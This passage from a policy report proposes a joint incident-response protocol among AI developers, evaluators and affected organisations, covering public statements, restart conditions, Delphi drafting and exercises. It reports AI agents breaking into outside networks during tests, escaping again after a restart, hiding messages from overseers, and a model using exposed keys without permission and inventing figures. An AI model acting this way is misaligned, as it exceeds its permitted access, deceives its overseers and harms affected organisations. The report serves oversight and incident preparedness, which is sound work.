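| Scope | Dates set by OpenAI, seven agreed questions | The board decides | From the first warning to the restart, including the company's decisions |
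| Evidence | Supplied by OpenAI, partly on request | The board can compel it | Investigators choose the searches and test a random sample for gaps |
| The model | No access | Investigators can test the parts | Supervised tests in a sealed environment |
| Conclusions | The investigators, after comments from OpenAI | The board | The investigators; parties comment once, in public |
| Removals | Almost anything not public | Law protects trade secrets, with an exception for safety | Only on listed grounds, with each cut marked; the regulator receives the full text |
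| Money | No fee, free use of models | Public funds | A fund that all the developers pay into |

The affected organisation should also be a party. In the Irish case, the supplier's records would show what the agents did after they got in, and its staff could challenge a developer's account of the damage. Hospital data could stay on the supplier's premises, where the investigators would read it.

Developers will object most to the wide scope and the limits on what they can remove. Their concern about secrets is reasonable, since a full transcript may reveal how a company trains its models. But the listed grounds for removal can include specific trade secrets, personal data and unrepaired flaws. "Commercially sensitive" would be too vague, because it could cover a description of the company's own mistakes. Without a law, these terms would bind only developers that signed them before an incident,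 when none knew which of them would be investigated.

### Public statements before anyone knows the cause

Each party should speak about its own systems. In the Irish case, the developer would describe the test and the model, the supplier would describe its services and data, and the Irish authority would advise hospitals and the public. Each party needs a named spokesperson who isn't also trying to stop the agents.

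An early statement can cover what happened, whether it is still happening, who may be affected, what they should do and when the next statement will come. It should leave out motives and blame. In July and August, press accounts commonly described the Hugging Face attack as an attempt to steal test answers, but the investigators later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

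A joint statement on Saturday evening might read:

> Saturday, 18:00 UTC. Early today, AI agents in a test entered the network of a company that supplies Irish hospitals. The test stopped at 11:52 UTC. Hospital services are running normally. We do not know whether the agents copied patient data. The supplier has checked two of its five servers and will finish the others tonight. Hospitals can call the supplier's incident desk at any hour. We will publish an update at 10:00 UTC on Sunday.

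Anyone who reports having no evidence should state what was searched, including the number of servers. "We have no evidence that the agents copied patient data" would sound more reassuring without those details, but it would also be true if nobody had looked.

Corrections should be dated and timed, and should leave the original wording visible. For example, a correction might read "Corrected Sunday, 14:20 UTC: the agents reached three servers, not two." The party that made the error should send the correction to everyone who received the original. If it only edits a web page without telling them, hospitals may rely on different versions of the facts.

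Joint statements prevent the parties from contradicting each other, but they can take too long. If seven parties approve a text one after another and each needs three hours, approval takes 21 hours. Under the protocol, the coordinator could instead send the draft to everyone at once and allow two hours for objections. A party could object only to factual errors, personal data or details of an unrepaired flaw. After that, the coordinator would publish the facts nobody disputes, and the parties could add separate statements.

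No party should be able to stop another from warning its own customers. Services Australia considered asking OpenAI to publish only by mutual agreement. This is understandable when a portal may still be vulnerable, but as a general rule it would let the organisation more embarrassed by the incident decide when to publish. If publication is delayed so that a flaw can be repaired, the delay should expire automatically after perhaps 72 hours unless the coordinator renews it.

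### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports of six earlier cases. Misalignment here means behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. In one case, a model looking for company earnings used exposed access keys without permission, failed to find the figures and invented them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

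Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate and decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

- Cases ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days
- Cases needing a minor investigation, within 12 business days
- Larger investigations, including those where OpenAI may need to notify outsiders, with no fixed timetable

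OpenAI's published reports describe what happened, any harm caused, how staff discovered the behaviour and what the company will do about it. This improves on its earlier practice, which it called "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI can now publish a report before it has solved the problem, and junior employees have a formal way to raise problems.

The missing timetable affects the incidents that matter most to outsiders. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slowest track (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). Complex cases need more time, but that is no reason to delay a short first statement. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack a day after finding the link, and published its technical report 36 days later. The framework could require the same two steps.

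OpenAI also still decides what counts as an incident to disclose. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI had not disclosed its agents' activity on the German wiki because, the company said, it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour already reported. The wiki's owner might have judged differently. The law did not clearly settle the matter either, as the case did not fit neatly into the EU code's reporting categories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A company's own framework can fill such a gap sooner than legislation can.

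One company's framework doesn't help the public interpret another company's silence. Suppose one developer publishes six incident reports in a quarter and a second publishes none. The second may have safer models, a narrower definition of an incident or worse monitoring. The first may look worse because it was more honest. That gives it a reason to tighten its reporting criteria, and it can do so without anyone's approval.

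A standard for all developers would use one definition, one set of deadlines and one way of counting. It would also need an outsider to check the cases that developers chose not to publish. OpenAI seems to accept much of this. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company called its framework a first step and plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Until they agree on those criteria, a joint protocol could require each developer to publish every quarter how many cases its staff flagged, disclosed, rejected and left open. An outside reviewer could read a random sample of the rejected cases.

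### Conditions for restarting the work

OpenAI's restart on 7 July is the clearest example of the danger of resuming too soon. Engineers had rebuilt the package server, removed a shared credential and blocked the route agents had used. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on 6 July, but within two days agents got out through a different flaw.

The repairs dealt with the server but not the model. OpenAI says that the agents had trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed, and they soon found a new way to leave each other messages. That training may have made them more likely to look for one. A restart therefore needs checks on the model's behaviour as well as on the security gap it used.

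| Condition | Who confirms it |
|---|---|
| Agents, their scripts and their accounts are gone from every affected system | The owner of each system |
| The known route is closed, and a fresh attempt to find others has failed | A tester who did not design the repair |
| No keys, tools or notes from earlier agents remain within reach | Developer and evaluator |
| The model no longer shows the behaviour in a sealed test, or the restart excludes it | Developer's safety staff, with the evaluator |
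| Monitoring raises an alarm and the halt switch works in a live trial | On-call engineer, with the coordinator watching |
| Investigators have complete, readable copies of the evidence | Lead investigator |
| Those approving the restart have read every earlier warning about the test | The approving executives, by signature |

The seventh condition is based on what happened in July, when the people who approved the restart did not have all the earlier warnings. Requiring a signature makes it harder for an executive to claim ignorance and gives staff a reason to collect the warnings in one file, though it won't make the executive read them carefully.

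A sealed test can't prove that a model is safe, because the model may behave differently when it has fewer chances to get out. The restart should therefore begin with a few agents on low-risk tasks, closely monitored for perhaps 48 hours, and stop automatically if any of them exceeds its limits. OpenAI moved in this direction after the attack by approving each type of work separately and keeping even lower-risk cyber tests off until someone had cleared them.

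The developer and the evaluator make the final decision together. The hospital supplier should confirm that its own network is clean, but a veto over another company's research would be hard to justify, and few developers would sign a protocol that included one. A fairer rule would give the supplier 24 hours to object in writing. An objection would keep the tests stopped until the coordinator had checked the disputed condition, or for a week at most.

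## Drafting, exercising and revising the protocol

A hospital supplier would want more time to object before a developer restarts its tests than the developer would want to give. Seven organisations will disagree about dozens of such details, and none can impose its version on the others, so they need a method for writing one text together.

### How Israelis and Jordanians wrote a joint procedure

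Emergency experts from Israel and Jordan together wrote a procedure for using social media after an earthquake. *Cross-border emergency coordination and communications using social media* (Simon, Aharonson-Daniel and colleagues, 2015) describes their method. The experts first searched the research literature for everything such a procedure might cover, then sorted the results into six categories with 30 sub-categories.

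They then put the list to 28 first responders and specialists in disaster management, command and control, or regional cooperation, in two rounds. All six categories and 26 of the 30 sub-categories reached the target of 75 per cent agreement, or 21 of the 28 experts. The researchers added flow diagrams and submitted the result for approval to a joint Israeli–Jordanian forum, whose members included ambulance staff, senior policymakers and academics.

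The forum tested the procedure in an earthquake exercise, where rescuers and their control centre shared updates in a closed Facebook group. The test was easy because the rescuers belonged to the forum's own working group and already knew the project. There is no sign that anyone has used the procedure in a real emergency.

The precedent is therefore mainly useful as a model for reaching agreement. A later project added the Palestinians. For *Regional Cross-border Disaster Collaboration*, Rinaldi (2022) interviewed 12 experts about that later project and identified three things that helped: building partnerships, the neutrality of the project and the people running it, and a realistic exercise scenario for testing the text. Rinaldi also identified nine difficulties, including political sensitivities. Twelve interviews can't show which factor mattered most, but the point about neutrality probably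 applies to AI incident protocols too. If OpenAI drafted a protocol and circulated it for comment, other parties would see it as OpenAI's own, so a university, a standards body or a health-sector sharing centre would be a better host.

### Delphi rounds and private votes

The two rounds were a modified version of the Delphi method, which surveys experts through a series of questionnaires. After each round, the organisers show the experts the group's answers and let them change their own. *The #chatsafe project*, which used Delphi to write guidelines on discussing suicide online, describes it as a technique for settling on best practice where evidence is limited or absent. Evidence on AI incident response is also limited or absent.

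Answers are normally anonymous. *Developing Reporting Guidelines for Social Media Research (RESOME)* explains that this gives participants equal weight and stops dominant personalities from steering the result. An engineer at a small evaluator could reject a rule that its largest customer wants without the customer learning who objected.

In an invented example, the drafters propose that a developer send a first notice within one hour of reasonably believing that agents have broken into an outside system. In the first round, 17 of 28 experts (61 per cent) agree. Several opponents comment that they accept the deadline but fear that a court will read the notice as a confession. The drafters add a sentence saying that a notice admits no fault, and in the second round 23 experts (82 per cent) agree.

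However, a percentage can hide a serious split. If the five remaining opponents all work for cloud providers, the rule passes even though the only companies able to isolate the machines reject it. In another project, *Continued Vigilance*, 188 German and 40 Israeli experts also used a 75 per cent threshold to judge a tool for assessing hospitals' readiness for biological emergencies. The Germans, at 82 per cent of the panel, could have reached the threshold on any question put to everyone, even if every Israeli disagreed.

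*Policies for managing emergency medical services in mass casualty incidents* (2017) found that European, Asian and Oceanic experts wanted crews to stay out of risk areas until somebody declared them safe, while Israeli, South African and North American experts rejected this. Averaging the regions' views would have produced a rule that half of them would not follow. The organisers of an AI protocol should therefore count the votes of each type of party separately, and no vote should impose a duty on an organisation that has not accepted it.

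Questionnaires also leave little room for discussion, as the RESOME plan acknowledges. The Israeli–Jordanian forum therefore used the nominal group technique at its approval meeting. Each person writes down ideas alone, the group hears them in turn and discusses them, and then everyone ranks them privately. Drafters of an AI incident protocol could settle most provisions by questionnaire and keep the meeting for the few on which the parties disagree, such as who may order a shutdown.

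*Minimum data set harmonization in the management of cross-border Multi Casualty Incidents* used Delphi for a narrower task, agreeing on the information that rescuers in any country should send up the chain of command. An item qualified if rescuers could feasibly collect it, could send it in real time and needed it to manage the incident well. The same three conditions would be a sensible filter for the headings of an AI protocol's first notice, since lawyers and engineers will each want to add more.

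Delphi measures expert opinion, so a panel can agree on a protocol that fails the first time anyone tries it. The drafters should start by going through the July timeline of the Hugging Face breach and asking what each party needed at each point. After the vote, the people who will be on call should test the protocol before any executive signs it.

### The common text, the role cards and the contact list

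The finished protocol should have three parts, because they have different readers and go out of date at different speeds.

The common text sets out the triggers, severity levels, decision rights and rules on evidence and publication. Five pages is a reasonable limit. Executives and lawyers approve it, and it should change once or twice a year.

Each person with a job to do gets a one-page role card. Here is one for the evaluator's on-call engineer in the Irish case:

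> **Use this card if** an agent acts outside the test's limits, or the developer asks you to halt the test.
>
> 1. Ask the cloud provider to cut the test machines' outside connections.
> 2. Stop all calls to the model. You do not need permission, and you should not wait for the provider.
> 3. Leave the machines switched on unless lives are in danger or agents are still reaching other organisations.
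> 4. Phone the developer within 10 minutes to confirm the halt.
> 5. Tell the coordinator, and the affected organisation if you know who it is.
> 6. Suspend automatic deletion of logs. Write down what you did, with times in UTC.
>
> **If you depart from this card,** tell the coordinator and write down why.

The card leaves out definitions, legal duties and the reasons for each step, which the engineer can read on a quieter day.

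The contact list is separate from the protocol so that changing a telephone number doesn't require seven signatures. One person at the coordinating organisation maintains the list, and every copy carries a date.

Some incidents will not fit the protocol, so it needs a rule for departing from it. Anyone may depart from a step that is impossible or would make matters worse, but must tell the other parties within 15 minutes and record the step, the time and the reason. An entry might read: "12:05 UTC. Cloud provider isolated the account without consulting the evaluator, whose phone number is not working. Told the coordinator at 12:09." This rule does not apply to the decision to restart a test, because waiting for that decision harms nobody.

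Honest departures from the protocol should carry no penalty, or people will stop recording them. The records also give early warning of practical drift. If three parties have skipped the same step within a year, the step is probably wrong, and the drafters should change it or find out why parties can't carry it out.

### A programme of exercises

The Future Society's report on its expert meeting says that exercises are mandatory and routine in aviation and nuclear safety, whereas many organisations with AI response plans have never tested them. Staff may have forgotten a procedure they trained on long ago, or changes in the technology may have made it outdated. According to National Law Review, the October practices from the three US agencies include drills, but these are for individual operators.

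The programme below starts with the cheapest test. The frequencies are suggestions.

| Exercise | How often | What the parties do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact test | Monthly, unannounced, sometimes at night | The coordinator calls every number, and whoever answers repeats the message back and finds the role card | Dead numbers, missing cards |
| Matching drill | Every three months | Two parties receive invented logs that share one credential, and send fingerprints to the coordinator | Formats that don't match, forgotten software |
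| Discussion | Twice a year, for half a day | Staff talk through an invented incident | Decisions that nobody owns, legal obstacles |
| Live rehearsal | Once a year | On-call staff halt a harmless test, isolate its machines and cancel dummy credentials | Missing access rights, steps that take too long |

Monthly contact tests are worthwhile because the chance that at least one number is out of date grows quickly. If each of seven numbers has a 2 per cent chance of going out of date in any month, the probability that all seven still work is 87 per cent after one month (0.98⁷) and 43 per cent after six months without a test (0.98⁴²).

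Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that a researcher found keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered. He also tried CISA's reporting platform, but the agency intended it for flaws affecting others. CISA learned of the problem from a reporter on 15 May 2026, then lost more time because it had no response playbook for its cloud systems and had to write one during the incident. A test message to the advertised address might have revealed beforehand that emails were going unanswered. CISA has published an account of its mistakes.

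Discussions and live rehearsals need people who run the exercise as well as people who take part. In the Israeli–Jordanian exercise, controllers ran the site, others played organisations that were absent, and evaluators recorded what the rescuers did. A script listed each event and when the staff would announce it, as Simon and colleagues describe. A script for the Irish case might begin like this:

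| Time | Event | Who hears of it |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A stolen credential opens a file server | Supplier only |
| 11:00 | A monitor flags an outside connection | Developer only |
| 11:35 | The evaluator's engineer doesn't answer the telephone | Developer |
| 12:10 | A message from the engineer's account claims that the test is under control | Developer and cloud provider |
| 13:00 | A journalist asks whether hospitals are safe | Supplier |

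The first two rows matter most. In an ordinary tabletop exercise, everyone sits in one room and hears the same account, so the participants know from the start that they are dealing with the same incident. OpenAI and Hugging Face did not know that on 17 July. Participants should therefore begin in separate rooms, preferably in separate cities, without being told who else is taking part.

People who run exercises for companies give similar advice, though many of them sell the service. In Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Howard Foard of the consultancy Booz Allen recommends measurable objectives, such as having technical staff follow the written procedure while an observer notes every improvised action. A software company quoted in the article suggests adding obstacles such as failed tools and time limits. Another practitioner warns that without a clear aim, participants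 end up playing a fantasy game with no measurable outcome.

Because a live rehearsal carries risks, every message should begin with the word "exercise", the credentials should not give access to real systems, and the supplier should practise disconnecting a copy of its system instead of the one hospitals are using. Everyone should also know a shared code word that ends the rehearsal if a real incident begins.

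### Exercises with AI developers since 2024

CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents on 13 June 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a cyber incident that involved an AI system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. Participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. Scale AI hosted a second exercise. The exercises were meant to find opportunities to share information and work out how government and companies should deal with each other, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

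The reported benefits were basic but useful. Tech Newsday's *Big tech firms and US government join together for first AI attack* reports that the first exercise helped CISA identify whom to call at each company. A CISA official told CyberScoop that part of the work was establishing a shared vocabulary with companies new to the field. According to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, CISA also published the scenario in three modules so other groups can reuse it. The public accounts do not give times, missed steps or failures, so readers cannot tell how well the participants did. OpenAI took part in 2024, but the contacts and vocabulary did not produce a working link between developer and victim, and two years later OpenAI still had no quick way to connect with Hugging Face. That doesn't show the exercise failed, since it rehearsed a different kind of incident.

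Later exercises seem to have been narrower. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have been privately rehearsing scenarios in which AI damages finance, telecommunications or utilities. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises. These may improve internal plans, but a company rehearsing alone has to guess what everyone else would do. RAND ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026 on a different threat, a Chinese campaign exploiting American unrest about AI. Players acting as policymakers found critical gaps between federal and state officials. The project, by Smith and colleagues, recommended establishing response playbooks and partnerships with developers before a crisis.

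Other countries are not obviously ahead. The World Internet Conference, a body based in China, reviewed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and listed cross-border exercises and improvement after incidents among the clearest gaps. The review relied on public information, so it would have missed any secret exercises.

### Whether exercises improve real responses

The direct evidence that exercises improve the response to a real emergency is weak. Skryabina and colleagues reviewed research on health emergency exercises in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017). Participants commonly gained knowledge and confidence, but much less research examined how they performed in a real emergency afterwards. Confidence is a poor substitute for measured performance, because people can feel ready for the wrong reasons. Comparing organisations that hold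 exercises with those that don't would not settle whether exercises help either, since the first group is probably better run anyway.

An exercise can expose a fault that still goes uncorrected. In May 2016, a year before the Manchester Arena bombing, the emergency services held a large terrorism exercise. It exposed the problem of relying on an overloaded police duty officer to keep the other services informed. The problem recurred on the night of the attack.

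The main reason to exercise an AI protocol is to find faults that somebody can then repair. An exercise can reveal a dead telephone number, for example, even though the incident is invented. Finding such faults gives no assurance that staff will cope under real pressure, but it justifies a contact test, which takes each party a few minutes. A half-day discussion with three people from each of seven parties takes 84 hours of staff time, which is worthwhile only if somebody fixes the faults it finds. Participants should give each fault an owner and a deadline before the session ends, and the next exercise should test the repair.

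### Measures and targets

Four measures cover most of a joint protocol's goals. The targets are illustrative, and the parties should revise them after the first two exercises.

| Measure | How to record it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first acknowledgement | From sending a notice until a person repeats its main points back | 15 minutes for the slowest party |
| Share of parties reached | Parties that acknowledged within an hour, divided by those that should have | 100 per cent of core members |
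| Time until all hold the same facts | Observers ask every party the same five questions every half hour | 2 hours |
| Decisions without an owner | Decisions that nobody took because each party thought another would | None |

The slowest acknowledgement time is more informative than the average. If six parties answer in 5 minutes and the seventh takes 3 hours, the average is 30 minutes, which is not close to any party's actual time and makes it harder to see which one needs help. Services Australia's handling of OpenAI's email would have failed this measure by a wide margin.

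The five questions could be whether agents are still running, which systems they reached, which credentials they used, who is leading the response, and when the next update is due. Observers should compare the answers with the script and with each other, because all seven parties could give the same wrong answer. They should accept "not yet known" as correct when it is true.

Targets give the parties a reason to hold easy exercises. If a regulator published the scores, a developer might warn its staff about a test call that was meant to be unannounced. The parties could share full results among themselves and give the regulator the list of faults and repairs, and the right to attend any exercise. Some regulators will also want the scores, and would lose useful information without them, but an honest list of faults is probably more useful than response times that make the parties look good.

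### NIST's workshop and its planned community

Drafters may eventually get help from NIST. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society joined its workshop on 14 May 2026, and NIST published the results in November as Internal Report 8621. The report warns that response procedures written for ordinary software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, MeriTalk reports. Participants discussed tabletop exercises on AI agent failures and wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to hand over evidence, according to ExecutiveGov. They also noted that the prompts and outputs investigators need may contain sensitive information, a conflict that any protocol will have to settle.

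NIST plans to set up a community of interest on incident management, in which organisations would exchange lessons, hold exercises and shape later guidance. It also plans to convene Task Group 8, a group on monitoring and containing agents. That group seems to exist already in some form, since ExecutiveGov reported in October that its members had commented on the ten practices.

The community could be a good place to compare failed exercises, which no developer has much reason to publish alone. But the plan has no deadlines, and a forum with hundreds of members is unlikely to write an operational text for seven particular organisations. Cost-effectiveness is another good reason not to wait. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank priorities in AI security, and incident response frameworks and playbooks came third on that measure but outside the top ten for importance,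 which suggests they are worth having mainly because they are cheap. A small group could write a protocol now and adopt NIST's terms when they appear.

### How to recognise a protocol that exists only on paper

A reviewer can learn a lot about a protocol in one day without reading the common text. The reviewer can first call the contact numbers, at 3 a.m. on a Sunday if possible, and ask whoever answers to find the role card. The reviewer can then ask two parties for their copies of the contact list and compare the dates, because different dates mean that nobody is maintaining the list.

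The reviewer next checks the exercise record. TechTarget's *How to conduct incident response tabletop exercises* notes that several standards require a documented report of exercises and that auditors may ask for one, so most organisations will have something to show. A record without failures should worry the reviewer. If a monthly contact test, run honestly, has a 20 per cent chance of finding a fault, the chance of 12 clean tests in a row is about 7 per cent (0.8¹²). Either the parties are unusually good or the tests are too easy. A log that shows no departures from the protocol during a real incident is also suspicious, because no incident follows a script exactly.

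The last check is to compare the date of the latest revision with the dates of incidents. The parties should review the text within 30 days of any real use, and also after a serious incident elsewhere that resembles the ones they plan for. They may reasonably decide to change nothing, provided they write down why. CISA promised regular updates when it announced its AI playbook. If CISA has not revised the playbook since the Hugging Face breach, developers should treat it as background reading.

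Outside findings could also prompt revisions. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a five-member board, without regulatory powers, to investigate major cyber incidents and emerging risks from AI. If Congress passes the bill, a reviewer could check whether the parties have responded to each of the board's recommendations.

A new protocol will fail some of these checks only because it has had no time to build up a record of failures and revisions. The reviewer should ask when its first live rehearsal will be and return the week after it. An old protocol that fails the checks should lose any credit it earns with regulators or customers, but the parties should keep it in force while they repair it, because even an outdated contact list may contain a few numbers that still work.
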